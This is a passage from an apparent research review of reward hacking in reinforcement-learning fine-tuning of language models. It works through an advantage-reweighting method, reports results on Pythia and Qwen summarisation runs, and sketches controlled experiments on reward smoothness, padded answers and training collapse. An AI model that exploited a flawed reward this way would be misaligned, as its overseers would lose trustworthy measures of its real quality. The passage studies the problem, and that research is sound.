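where $\bar h$ is the average of the group's features. The method multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two outputs both have an advantage of +0.5, and their features lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the average. Their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the first advantage shrinks to +0.3 and the second becomes −0.5.

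The paper describes this as giving less weight to unreliable outputs, but the example shows that it can also reverse their updates. The method sets $\epsilon$ so that a fixed share of each batch has its sign reversed, which was 40% in one set of runs.

On the Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model won 60.0% of comparisons with human-written references after this training, against 21.0% with Dr. GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no gain (66.0% against 66.9%), and a rival method reached 78.3%. The new method also didn't prevent a collapse when the drift penalty was very small. Ackermann and two other researchers worked on both this study and the one on gradient penalties, so the studies aren't fully independent.

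Ono and colleagues partly control for differences in learning speed by comparing policies that have drifted equally far from the starting model. At equal drift, the reward model ranked their policy's outputs more accurately than the Dr. GRPO policy's. Their policy's final true reward was also higher than the best Dr. GRPO reached at any point, so stopping the Dr. GRPO run early wouldn't have closed the gap.

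The method is designed for errors that depend on the exact weights of the reward model. If a reward model strongly prefers long answers, a long answer may keep a large advantage after any small change in the weights, and training will reinforce it. The method also resembles rounding, because it weakens or reverses updates based on small differences in score. Its success is therefore compatible with the idea that small differences in a learned reward are often unreliable, even though the reward stays continuous.

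### The missing controlled comparison

None of these studies varies the smoothness of a reward while holding its accuracy, scale and speed of learning fixed. The effect of using graded scores instead of two values can be partly worked out mathematically. Replacing a graded score of 0.6 with a random verdict that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise only adds noise that averages zero. Without division by the standard deviation, the expected update therefore stays the same, and the two-valued reward reinforces the padded answer in the earlier example just as strongly on average.

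Ordinary rounding does change the average score that an output earns, so its effect would have to be tested by experiment. The task would need a true reward that researchers can calculate, like the explanations of allowed and blocked requests. Researchers could build a graded proxy and a rounded one that overrate the same kind of output, with the same accuracy and reward variance on the starting policy's outputs and the same scale relative to the drift penalty. Accuracy and variance change as the policy changes, so researchers would have to keep measuring both. They would also have to compare the true reward at equal drift or equal proxy reward instead of after equal numbers of steps.

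Researchers could test insensitivity by comparing two reward models with the same accuracy and variance, one of which changes its scores more when an answer is reworded without changing its quality. To test flat optima, they could compare policies that were trained on the same reward and reached the same proxy score with the same drift, and check whether those at flatter optima have a higher true reward.

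Such experiments would need many runs, because hacking depends partly on chance. If half the runs collapse with one reward and a fifth collapse with another, detecting the difference reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% level) takes about 39 runs with each reward. Most of the comparisons above used one to three runs.
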